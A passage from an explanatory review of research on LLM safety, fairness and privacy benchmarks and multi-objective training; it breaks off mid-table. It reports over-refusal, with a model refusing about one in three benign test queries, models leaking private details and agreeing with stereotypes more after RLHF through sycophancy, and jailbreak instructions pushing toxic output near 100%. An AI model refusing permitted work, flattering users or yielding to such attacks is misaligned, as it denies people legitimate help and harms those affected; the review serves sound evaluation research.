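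The scores don't all mean the same thing, even though they share a range. According to an earlier paper on the platform, *aiXamine* (2025), the income test covers education, working hours and type of job as well as gender, race and age. A model therefore loses points for correctly predicting that professionals earn more than clerks. The model listed as GPT-5 scored 92 for both gender and race but only 53 for type of job.

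The other three fairness tests check whether a model relies on stereotypes, whether it picks insulting words for one gender, and whether it refuses to state preferences, including about music. None of the four tests compares how often a model refuses legitimate requests from different groups of users, so a model could score well and still have the unequal error rates that audits of moderation services have found.

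### What the privacy tests measure

The privacy score is the average of four tests, which measure three different things.

- **Memorised data.** The Enron test uses 400 prompts to try to extract people's e-mail addresses from a well-known collection of company e-mails. Half of the prompts first give the model five real names and addresses as examples. The ECHR test uses 600 passages from the European Court of Human Rights with a name, date or place missing, and checks whether the model fills it in.
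- **Willingness to disclose.** PII Awareness (PII stands for personally identifiable information) makes 560 requests for details such as bank accounts and home addresses. The researchers test each model with and without a reminder to follow a strict privacy policy.
- **Agreement with human norms.** ConfAIde describes 196 situations, and the model rates from −100 to 100 how well each fits people's expectations of privacy. The researchers calculate the correlation r between its ratings and those of real people.

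A correlation runs from −1 to 1, so they convert it:

ConfAIde score = 50 × (r + 1)

A model whose ratings were unrelated to people's views would score 50. GPT-4o's score of 82.7 corresponds to a correlation of 0.65, and Qwen3.5-27B's score of 55.2 to a correlation of 0.10. The correlation also ignores constant differences, so rating every situation 30 points more acceptable than people do would not lower a model's score.

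The other three tests check only for leaks, so a model that refused every request would get full marks on them. They don't detect a refusal to share information with someone entitled to it, such as the university employee who needs a student's account number to pay a stipend. The privacy score therefore covers only part of contextual integrity.

### Which scores rise and fall together

Deniz and colleagues calculated how the group scores vary together across models.

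| Scores compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding over-refusal and jailbreak robustness | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 |
| Avoiding over-refusal and safety alignment | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
| Privacy and safety alignment | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Privacy and each other group (average size, ignoring sign) | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| Avoiding made-up facts and writing secure code | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.81 |

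Models that resist jailbreaks tend to refuse more harmless requests, which the researchers call a "safety tax". The correlation is fairly weak (−0.39), with differences in jailbreak robustness accounting for about 15% of the variation in over-refusal. Differences in safety alignment account for about 5%, and the interval for that correlation only just excludes zero.

Privacy scores correlate only weakly with scores in most of the other groups. Excluding safety alignment, the seven correlations average about 0.09. The widths of the intervals imply a sample of roughly 100 models, and at that size even unrelated scores would have an average correlation of about 0.08, ignoring sign. The correlation with safety alignment is clearer, but that may partly be because models score higher for refusing in both groups of tests.

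The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the models as independent. Five Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion to 122 billion parameters all scored between 98 and 100 on jailbreak robustness, between 78 and 80 on over-refusal and between 48 and 55 on privacy. They come from one developer and had similar training, so they are closer to one observation than to five.

The safety tax also depends heavily on one test, OR-Bench. The model gpt-oss-120b, which She and colleagues used as a guardrail, scored 91.9 on jailbreak robustness and 72.4 on over-refusal, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8 and 94.0 (higher is better on both). Almost all of the 21.6-point gap in over-refusal comes from OR-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b answered 15% of the prompts and Llama answered 95%. On the other three over-refusal tests, their averages were 91.7 and 93.6.

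OR-Bench's developers had a language model rewrite toxic requests into harmless ones that other models were likely to refuse. Some of the rewritten requests are arguably not harmless. One published example asks how to process large volumes of money "in a way that doesn't raise suspicion", which a bank might want its chatbot to refuse. A flaw in XSTest, another of the four tests, has the opposite effect. Refusing its harmful prompts raises the over-refusal score, which makes the trade-off look smaller.

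### Contrasting models

The averages hide large differences between models. Several names in the paper's tables refer to smaller versions, according to its setup notes. "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-3.5" is Claude 3.5 Haiku, and "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5. This report's table uses the full names.

| | Safety alignment | Jailbreak robustness | Avoiding over-refusal | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
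| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 51.4 | 94.4 | 67.5 | 91.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 61.5 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 71.2 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.6 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 68.8 | 69.4 |

GPT-4o had the highest privacy score but resisted only 5% of attacks in which another language model kept rewriting the prompt. Qwen3.5-27B resisted 99% of these attacks, but when the researchers simply asked it for personal details, it withheld them only 26% of the time, or 69% with the privacy reminder. An operator who chose Qwen3.5-27B for its resistance to attack would need some other protection for personal data.

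Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest safety alignment score but one of the lowest over-refusal scores. Deniz and colleagues describe it as refusing one in three benign queries. That figure is an average over four tests designed to provoke refusals, so the rate in ordinary use would almost certainly be lower. The model answered between 20% and 91% of prompts correctly, depending on the test.

### The 21.7-point fall in privacy

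The privacy score fell by 21.7 points from GPT-4o to "GPT-5", while the overall score rose by 3.8. The individual test scores show which tests account for the drop.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | Effect on privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 96.3 | 10.0 | −21.6 |
| ECHR | 86.7 | 88.5 | +0.5 |
| PII Awareness | 98.8 | 97.5 | −0.3 |
| ConfAIde | 82.7 | 81.4 | −0.3 |
| All four | 91.1 | 69.4 | −21.7 |

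Nearly all of the fall comes from the Enron test. On the other three tests, the two models average 89.4 and 89.1. GPT-5 mini was only slightly more willing than GPT-4o to give out details such as bank accounts, withholding them 94.9% of the time without the privacy reminder, compared with 97.5% for GPT-4o. Its judgements about privacy matched people's about as closely as GPT-4o's did. It failed the Enron test, producing the right email address about nine times in ten. But an address often follows a pattern based on the person's name, so some correct answers may be guesses, particularly after five examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld the address 91.5% of the time without examples and 2% of the time with them.

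This comparison is also between a full-sized model and a smaller one, so it can't isolate the effect of a new generation. The second-largest fall, 13.5 points between Llama 3.2 and Llama 4, has the same problem because the older model has only 3 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from the older generation, scored 74.4 on privacy, almost the same as Llama 4's 74.5.

Deniz and colleagues count privacy declines in five of seven model families and conclude that more capable models tend to protect privacy less well. The declines are smaller where the old and new models are similar in size or type: 2.1 points for Claude Haiku, 4.1 for Gemma and 6.8 for Qwen. Grok improved by 1.0 point. The researchers attribute the declines to particular choices of data and training, not to capability itself.

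### How the weights change the ranking

A model's overall score depends on the weight given to each property. Deniz and colleagues made six sets of weights for different uses, such as healthcare, coding and customer service, and ranked the 15 best models under each. Four models came first in at least one ranking. GPT-4o was first for research and fourteenth for coding. On average, 27% of model pairs changed order between two sets of weights.

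The published scores are enough to reproduce such a reversal. GPT-5 mini scored 69.4 on privacy and averaged 83.4 on the other eight groups, while GPT-4o scored 91.1 on privacy and averaged 76.4 on the others. The first row below weights every group equally, and the second uses weights invented for this example.

| Weight on privacy | Weight on the other eight together | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
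| 1/9 | 8/9 | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| 40% | 60% | 77.8 | 82.3 |

GPT-4o takes the lead from GPT-5 mini once privacy counts for about a quarter of the total score. Without the Enron test in the privacy score, GPT-5 mini would stay ahead until privacy counted for about 97%. The choice of tests can therefore affect the ranking as much as the choice of weights, and it is harder for readers to notice.

Reversals are common among these 15 models partly because their overall scores are close, between 75 and 82. Large differences across the full set of models are more stable. When the researchers drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, one of the same four models ranked first in 82% of them. An operator can use the overall ranking to rule out weak models, but needs its own weights to choose between strong ones. It should also set a minimum for each requirement, because in a weighted average a very good jailbreak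 score can make up for a serious privacy problem.

### Good behaviour in one category doesn't guarantee it in another

Many of the tests divide their prompts into categories, such as kinds of harm or methods of attack. For each model and test, Deniz and colleagues subtracted the worst category score from the best, then averaged these gaps.

| Group of tests | Average gap between best and worst category (points) |
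|---|---|
| Jailbreak robustness | 47.0 |
| Over-refusal | 41.1 |
| Privacy | 23.9 |
| Fairness | 18.4 |
| Safety alignment | 16.8 |

The jailbreak categories are mostly methods of attack, so the 47-point gap means that a model that resists role-play may fail against a request written in code. Safety alignment is a better measure of how models handle different kinds of harm, and its gap is much smaller. On a single test, Grok 3 mini scored above 90 in two categories of harm and below 70 in three others.

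Some of the average gap is due to chance, as it was in Sabadin and colleagues' simulation of groups with identical error rates. One of the safety tests here has 550 prompts in 14 categories, or about 39 each. Grok's gap is too large to be explained by chance, because its test has about 150 prompts per category.

Deniz and colleagues compare the pattern to overfitting and suggest that models learn to refuse familiar kinds of request without understanding the risk. That is plausible, but they didn't check which categories appeared in each model's training, and some categories may be harder than others. The gap matters to an operator whatever its cause, because a system with an average safety score of 90 could still fail a third of the time in one category.

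### Why these correlations don't establish a trade-off

A correlation across models doesn't show that improving one property harms another, because the models differ in size, data, training and filters all at once. Small models, for example, do badly at both facts and code, which probably explains much of the 0.73 correlation between those two groups.

Despite the safety tax, a newer model can improve on its predecessor in both jailbreak robustness and over-refusal. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, jailbreak robustness rose from 70.5 to 98.5, and the over-refusal score improved from 67.2 to 82.3. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, robustness rose from 49.7 to 70.3, and the over-refusal score improved from 90.4 to 94.4. The trade-off therefore isn't fixed, though either newer model might have refused even fewer harmless requests if it had been less resistant to attack.

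The paper also compares models that share a base but had different further training, which is closer to an experiment. When developers trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, its score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 on deliberately altered text and from 79.4 to 10.0 on unusual writing styles. Deniz and colleagues describe this as a collapse of robustness. But the writing-style test only requires the model to label a sentence as positive or negative, so guessing would score about 50. A score of 10 suggests that many answers contained no usable label, perhaps because the model's long reasoning reached the 2,048-token limit.

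The scores may also be distorted because the general-purpose judge, gpt-oss-120b, was one of the models under test. Group scores from a second judge, Gemma 3 27B, correlated at 0.985 with the first judge's. This makes a serious distortion by one judge unlikely, but both judges could have made the same mistakes.

The individual scores are also mostly out of date, because the researchers last tested the companies' models in November and December 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since. The finding that privacy needs its own test is more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on which model scored highest.

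### DecodingTrust, an earlier attempt

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, including toxicity, stereotypes, fairness and privacy. It mainly compares those two models, though an appendix extends the tests to open models such as Llama 2 and Alpaca. *aiXamine* reuses some of these tests and adds a separate measure of over-refusal, which *DecodingTrust* lacked.

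*DecodingTrust* changed the instructions given to a model without changing the model itself. The probability of toxic output stayed below 32% with ordinary instructions but rose to almost 100% with instructions designed to get past the safeguards. The instructions must have caused that increase, whereas a difference between two companies' models could have many causes. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but more vulnerable to these instructions, possibly because it followed them more precisely.

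Its privacy tests were also closer to a guardrail's job because, besides extracting Enron addresses, the researchers gave the models personal information during a conversation and checked whether they later revealed it. A hotel's chatbot is more likely to leak a guest's address that way than to recite one from its training data.

### The missing experiment

To learn how a guardrail affects safety, fairness and privacy, researchers would have to keep the base model fixed and change only the guardrail. No published study seems to have done this while measuring all three.

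Several studies come close to measuring a guardrail's own effect on safety, fairness and privacy together. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) separates the guardrail from the base model, but it measures risk, usability and delay. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tests guardrails for text, images and sound on safety, utility and reliability. One model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, scored 80.3 on safety but only 34.5 on utility because it flagged too much harmless material. *SafeGPT* (2026) removes the parts of a guardrail one at a time, which is the right kind of experiment, but it covers only data leaks. Without pattern matching, recall on personal identifiers fell by 55 points, while removing the component that recognises names made no difference on that test.

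*GLiNER Guard* (2026) covers harmful content and personal data, but its privacy benchmark is synthetic Russian text. *PromptGuard* (2025) gives figures for safety, fairness and privacy as part of a theoretical analysis, including an "expected" reduction of 70–85% in leaks of personal information. In *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025), Meng, Cong and colleagues measured all three before and after adding a defence, but their defences retrain or edit the base model, and they deliberately left out external filters.

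The missing experiment wouldn't need much new technology. Researchers could run an open model on their own machines, first alone and then with each of several guardrails, using the same prompts every time. They could use many of the *aiXamine* tests for safety and over-refusal. For fairness, they would need harmless and harmful requests from different groups of users, to compare error rates across groups. For privacy, they would need pairs of cases in which the same information goes to a rightful recipient and to a stranger. Without these pairs, a guardrail that blocked every address would get a perfect score.

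## Training one model for several requirements

A guardrail can block a bad answer or trigger another attempt, but the base model still has to write a good one. If the model can't discuss overdoses with a nurse without also giving dangerous advice, filtering its answers won't give the nurse a safe one. Some researchers therefore try to train the base model to meet several requirements. If this works, fewer answers need blocking, but developers have to retrain the model when the requirements change.

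Training experiments also give better evidence about conflicts between requirements than the correlations across 121 finished models, which differed in many ways at once. Researchers can start from one model, change only its training, and measure how well it meets each requirement before and after.

### What training on general preferences changed

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested how this affects properties that the people comparing answers may not have considered. They used four small models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, and about 100,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

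The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then learned from the comparisons by one of two methods. In PPO, a second model scores new answers and training reinforces the high-scoring ones. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate scoring model. The table gives the average change over all four models and both methods, as a percentage of the starting score.

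| Property | What the test counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | Wrong actions the model failed to recognise as wrong | 31% fewer |
| Stereotypes | Biased statements the model agreed with | 150% more |
| Truthfulness | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 25% fewer |
| Privacy | Personal details the model revealed | 12% more |
| Toxicity | Toxic text in the model's completions | No clear change |

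The researchers suggest that the training made the models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user, and that this explains the rise in stereotypes. It might also explain some of the improvement in moral judgement. The correct answer in that test was always "yes, this is immoral", so a model that had simply become more likely to say yes would score better. The same model would score worse on the stereotype test, where every statement was biased and "yes, I agree" was always the wrong answer.

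In the privacy test, the user gave the model a personal detail, stressed that it was private, and then asked for it. Leaks increased mainly after PPO or DPO, which may have taught the models to comply with the latest request. Stereotypes increased mainly during the imitation stage.

These models are small and old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the cause that Li and colleagues propose is general. People chose the better answer overall without marking which answers protected privacy or avoided bias, so the training did not directly target either property. The obvious remedy is to make each requirement an explicit part of training.

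### Combining debiasing with differential privacy

One way to build privacy into training is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. A training method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, adding someone's data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%. Practical versions usually allow a small probability that this limit fails. To enforce the limit, developers cap the influence of each training example and add random noise.

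Differential privacy protects people whose data is in the training set, but it doesn't stop a hotel's chatbot from looking up one guest's address and giving it to another.

Differential privacy can also make a model less fair. Earlier research on classifiers found that it reduces accuracy most for groups with little data. Unfamiliar examples call for larger changes to the model, so the cap removes more of what the model would have learned from them. *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (Matzken, Eger and Habernal, 2023) examined whether this also happens in models that generate text.

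They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sentences from books. For fairness, they used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each text with the gendered words swapped, such as "she" for "he". They measured gender bias partly by comparing sentences such as "This man is a carpenter" and "This woman is a carpenter". The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the male version a higher probability, so 50% means no overall bias toward either gender.

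Privacy was measured by trying to identify which texts had been in the training data and counting the share identified. Writing ability was measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Training | Male version more likely | Training texts identified | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.1% | 6.0% | 17.8 |
| Swapped genders | 55.1% | 7.6% | 18.0 |
| Differential privacy | 43.6% | 5.7% | 91.2 |
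| Both | 43.7% | 2.9% | 34.4 |

Combining the two methods halved leakage without worsening bias, but almost doubled perplexity. There are two reasons to doubt this apparent support for training on both requirements.

The attack on privacy was weak. The researchers set it to wrongly identify at most 10% of the texts outside the training data as training texts. If the real rate was near that limit, picking texts at random at that rate would have identified about 10% of the training texts, more than the attack found in any of the models. Swapping genders also changes the training text, which can confuse the attack without giving anyone more protection. Matzken and colleagues warn that a better result against such attacks doesn't necessarily mean a stronger formal privacy guarantee.

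The bias result may have arisen because the noise added for differential privacy prevented GPT-2 from learning much from the books, including their biases. The model scored 43.7% before any of this training, almost exactly what it scored after training with differential privacy. The experiment therefore can't show that a model could learn a new task well while remaining both private and fair.

### SPIN: removing weights that two requirements share

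Another approach is to edit a finished model. In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model to handle privacy better made it handle fairness worse. They suspected that both depend on some of the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so training for one disturbs the other. Their method, SPIN, finds these shared weights, which the paper calls neurons, and switches them off without further training.

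SPIN starts with two sets of questions and answers, one about fairness and one about privacy. For each set, it gives every weight an importance score:

importance = average over the examples of |weight × gradient|

The gradient is how fast the model's loss on an example changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.04 on every example has an importance of 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02.

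SPIN then selects weights as follows:

1. It takes the most important weights for fairness, within each part of the model. The share it takes is tiny. At one in a million, it would be about 7,000 weights in a model with 7 billion.
2. It takes the same share of the most important weights for privacy.
3. It keeps only the weights that are on both lists.
4. It removes from this list any weights that matter for general abilities, and sets the rest to zero.

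A weight that matters only for fairness therefore stays as it was, and so does one that matters for fairness, privacy and ordinary questions.

The theoretical argument uses mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Suppose the model's internal representation of a fairness question consists of X and Z₁, and that of a privacy question consists of Y and Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are the parts that overlap. The chain rule of information theory gives

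I(X, Z₁; Y, Z₂) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z₂ | Y) + I(Z₁; Y | X) + I(Z₁; Z₂ | X, Y)

None of these terms can be negative, and the last is positive if Z₁ and Z₂ share information that X and Y don't contain. Removing Z₁ and Z₂ leaves only the first term, so the two representations must have less in common. Qian and colleagues measured this overlap in four models and found that SPIN reduced it.

Less overlap doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour. A model whose internal activity was random noise would have no overlap but would be useless. The theory explains why SPIN might separate fairness from privacy, but only experiments can show whether either improves.

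The experiments used four models with 7 billion parameters each. The main measure was awareness, the share of questions on a topic that a model handles appropriately, according to another language model. In the table, the first number in each pair is for fairness and the second is for privacy.

| Model | Original | Full fine-tuning | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 66.8 / 74.1 | 54.2 / 79.0 | 75.0 / 84.5 |
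| Mistral v0.2 | 62.3 / 66.4 | 55.7 / 77.9 | 63.4 / 71.5 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 55.0 / 37.6 | 40.5 / 53.0 | 57.8 / 44.1 |
| Llama 2 | 73.9 / 75.0 | 54.8 / 67.6 | 77.5 / 84.3 |

SPIN raised both scores in every model. For Qwen2, the paper reports relative gains of 12.2% and 14.0%, or about 8 and 10 points. Switching off random weights did not reliably improve both scores, so which weights are switched off matters. General abilities were almost unchanged on nine benchmarks.

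Fine-tuning still gave the better privacy score on Mistral and Vicuna. Its poor fairness scores are odd, because half of the fine-tuning data was about fairness. Llama 2 got worse on both requirements, which a trade-off between them can't explain. The fine-tuning data or settings may have been poor, and better ones might have narrowed SPIN's lead.

### Does awareness lead to fair and private behaviour?

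Prompts in the awareness tests request biased content or private information, and the tests measure how often the model responds appropriately, which often means refusing. SPIN made the models use phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often, so some of the improvement may come from greater caution. Refusing too much would also raise a model's scores. The general benchmarks are poor at detecting excessive refusal because they are mostly multiple-choice or classification tests.

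Awareness also measures only part of each requirement. It is scored one answer at a time, so it can't show whether a model refuses legitimate requests from one group more often than from another. A model that never shared personal information, even with people entitled to it, would have perfect privacy awareness.

Qian and colleagues don't expect SPIN to solve these problems alone and suggest using it alongside ordinary training. It runs once before deployment and works with a few hundred examples, so it is easy to try. A developer would still have to test the edited model on legitimate requests and compare its error rates between groups.

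### Weighted sums and floors

To train for several requirements directly, developers need a rule for deciding which model is best when no model is best at everything. The simplest is a weighted sum:

total score = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness

Another is to maximise one score while keeping the other above a minimum, or floor. Suppose a developer can choose between three models with these invented scores:

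| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal weights | 60% on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 65 | 66 |
| C | 45 | 95 | 70 | 65 |

The developer would choose A if helpfulness gets more than 55% of the weight and C if it gets less, so no weights would lead to B. But B is Pareto-optimal, because neither A nor C is better on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The developer would choose B if the goal were instead the most helpful model with a harmlessness score of at least 55.

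A floor is also easier to discuss than a set of weights. A hotel manager may not know what "60% helpful and 40% harmless" means, but can decide how often the chatbot may give harmful advice.

### MOPO: training with floors

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, turned this idea into a training method, MOPO. Its data consists of pairs of answers, with a separate preference for each objective. One answer might be more helpful and the other more harmless. MOPO looks for the model that does the following:

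maximise p − τ × KL, subject to q ≥ b

Here p is the probability that the model's answer beats a comparison answer on the main objective, q is the same probability for a secondary objective, and b is the floor. KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and τ sets the penalty for moving. Each secondary objective has its own q and b.

To enforce the floor, MOPO gives the secondary objective a weight, λ, which rises when the model is below the floor and falls when it is above. For a given λ, the best model changes the probability of each answer by this factor:

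new probability / old probability = exp[(p + λq)/τ − 1]

Suppose τ is 0.5, answer X has a p of 0.8 and a q of 0.2, and answer Y has a p of 0.6 and a q of 0.7. If λ is 0, Y's factor is 0.67 times X's, because only the main objective counts. If the model is below the floor and λ rises to 1, Y's factor becomes 1.82 times X's. MOPO then trains the language model to imitate the answers, giving more weight to those with higher factors.

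The two approaches are closer than the three-model example suggests, because the formula contains a weighted sum, p + λq. A language model chooses its answers at random, so in theory it can mix different kinds of behaviour. A model that answered like A 73% of the time and like C otherwise would average 55 on harmlessness, which meets the floor, and about 78 on helpfulness, which is higher than B's score. The right weights could also lead to this mixture, so the practical advantage of a floor is that training finds the weights.

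The mixture meets the floor of 55 only on average, and almost three quarters of its answers come from behaviour that scores 40. MOPO's floors apply to averages like this one, so they don't guarantee a minimum for any single answer, kind of harm or group of users.

MOPO makes a floor safer to rely on by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of q, because a model can appear to meet a floor on limited data and then miss it in use. But developers often don't know which floors are achievable, so the practical version regularly resets b to a fraction of the model's recent score. If the fraction were 0.9 and the model had reached 0.70, the next floor would be 0.63. Such a floor limits sudden losses, but it isn't a fixed standard that the operator chose. Agnihotri (2025), whose doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* includes MOPO, also warns that methods that enforce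 limits through adjustable penalties often enforce them weakly.

In the test with the most objectives, Zephyr-7B, an open model, was trained to be helpful, humorous and harmless. Other models scored its answers, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| MODPO, a weighted sum | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
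| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Training for a single objective seriously damaged performance on the others, and MOPO avoided this. It also beat MODPO on all three objectives. But PARM, an earlier method that takes the user's preferred weights as an input, scored higher than MOPO on harmlessness. An operator who cares most about safety might reasonably prefer PARM, so the abstract's claim that MOPO dominates earlier methods is too strong here. The remaining tests covered pairs of the same objectives, and the quality and accuracy of summaries. None covered privacy or fairness between groups.

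### MGDA-Decoupled: combining gradients

Developers can also decide how to balance the objectives at each step of training. Each objective has a loss, and the gradient of that loss shows how to change the model's weights to reduce it. When two gradients conflict, averaging them can improve one objective but worsen the other.

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead chooses the mixture of gradients with the smallest length. Where possible, a small step against this mixture reduces every loss. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, modified the method to give more weight to objectives that still have a long way to go. They divide each gradient by its loss before calculating the weights, then apply those weights to the original gradients. For two conflicting objectives, the weight on the first is

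c₁ = (|h₂|² − h₁·h₂) / |h₁ − h₂|²

where h₁ and h₂ are the gradients divided by their losses, and the second objective gets 1 − c₁.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (3, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. The table shows how fast each loss falls at the start of a step. A negative number means the loss rises.

| Method | Weight on helpfulness | Fall in helpfulness loss | Fall in harmlessness loss |
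|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| MGDA-Decoupled, equal losses | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| MGDA-Decoupled, harmlessness loss twice as high | 0.16 | −1.08 | 1.20 |

The plain average makes the model less harmless. MGDA-Decoupled improves both objectives by the same amount when their losses are equal, but it makes the model less helpful when the harmlessness loss is twice the helpfulness loss. The method chooses weights that improve both objectives when applied to the rescaled gradients, but it then applies them to the original gradients, where they may not improve both. MGDA-Decoupled can therefore trade one objective for another, although the paper describes it as finding a shared direction of improvement.

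In practice the gains were small. The researchers trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model and a 0.5-billion-parameter model on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared their answers with the best ones in the dataset. The net win rate (wins minus losses) rose by 2.3 points for the larger model and 4.7 for the smaller one. For the larger model, MGDA-Decoupled beat a plain average of the gradients by only 0.3 to 0.7 points on each objective.

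These four objectives rarely conflict, so they are an easy test. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger benefits for objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but they did not train on harmlessness. They also describe their method as fairer, meaning that no objective gets neglected, not that groups of users are treated equally.

### MORA: rewriting the training prompts

All of these methods leave the training prompts unchanged. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that the prompts cause much of the conflict between safety and helpfulness. If someone asks only for something dangerous, a safe answer can hardly be helpful. In their tests on such prompts, more than 30% of the model's answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and generating 64 answers instead of 16 didn't produce better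 ones.

Their method, MORA, creates prompts that allow an answer to be both safe and helpful:

1. It finds prompts on which the model's answers score badly for helpfulness.
2. A language model combines each one with a different kind of request. For instance, it might turn a request for ways to break into a house into a question from someone who has lost their keys and wants to get back in safely.
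3. The model in training writes several answers to each new prompt, and MORA keeps prompts that produce both safe and unsafe answers.
4. It pairs the most helpful safe answer with the least helpful unsafe one, and trains the model to prefer the first. If there are several versions of a prompt, it uses the one with the biggest gap in helpfulness.

Suppose the safe answers to a prompt have helpfulness scores of 4 and 2, and the unsafe ones have scores of 5 and 1. MORA pairs the safe answer that scored 4 with the unsafe answer that scored 1. The model isn't trained to choose between the unsafe answer that scored 5 and the safe one that scored 2. It therefore learns that safety and helpfulness often go together, but gets little practice at choosing between them when they conflict.

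Training on both objectives together produced strong results. In the main test, the version of Llama 3 that the researchers started from was harmless in 46.7% of cases and had a helpfulness win rate of 50.0%.

| Training | Harmless | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

The paper gives MORA's average as 86.67%, 4.6 points above the best alternative. The two scores in the table average 87.84%, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. When the researchers trained Llama 3 on one objective after another and added truthfulness, MORA reached 99.7% for harmlessness, 76.6% for helpfulness and 72.5% for truthfulness. The best alternative scored 87.3%, 71.6% and 66.6%.

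This is good evidence that a trade-off seen in one set of training data isn't a fixed limit, but it doesn't show that the trade-off has gone. The harmlessness test consists of plainly harmful requests, so a model that refused them all would get full marks. The helpfulness test consists of ordinary requests. A model could do well on both and still refuse the nurse's question about overdoses. MORA also had thousands of newly written prompts that the other methods lacked, so some of the gain may come from fresh data in general.

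### Predicting which objectives conflict

Knowing before training whether two objectives conflict would save a lot of work. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, September 2026) tested two ways of predicting this that take little compute. The first is the conflict rate, the share of answer pairs in which the better answer on one objective is the worse answer on the other. If the more helpful answer is the less correct one in 27 of 1,000 pairs, the rate is 2.7%. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on answers that the model writes before this training.

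One study paired helpfulness with seven other qualities and trained models with MODPO at several weights. For verbosity, it trained models towards both longer and shorter answers.

| Paired with helpfulness | Who labelled the data | Correlation | Conflict rate | Did both improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 3% | At every weight |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 7% | At every weight |
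| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 20% | At two of five weights |
| Longer answers | People | −0.16 | 23% | At one weight |
| Shorter answers | People | 0.16 | 77% | Never |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | Never |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | Never |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | Never |

The predictions worked well on data labelled by people but failed on data labelled by GPT-4, where high correlations suggested that the objectives were compatible, yet the second one always got worse. Part of the reason is that these models produced very long, repetitive answers, some averaging about 970 words. When the researchers generated new answers from the same models with a limit on repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, which fits the predictions better. The apparent conflict between honesty and helpfulness therefore came at least partly from how the models generated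 text.

A developer who trusted the first scores might have accepted a trade-off that didn't exist. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained each model only once and used other models to score the answers.

They also studied helpfulness and harmlessness, which did trade off against each other. Answers became more harmful as helpfulness was given more weight. An operator who wants a new balance can sometimes avoid training again by averaging the two nearest trained models, which gives a rough substitute. For example, a model halfway between those trained at weights of 0.2 and 0.4 can stand in for one trained at 0.3. The averaged models were usually closer to directly trained ones than the nearest existing model was, but neither substitute was reliable at every weight. Changing a guardrail's settings is simpler still, since the base model stays unchanged.

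### Adding fairness and privacy to the objectives

None of these experiments trained or edited a model for safety, fairness and privacy together. The table shows what their main experiments covered.

| | Safety | Fairness | Privacy | Other objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
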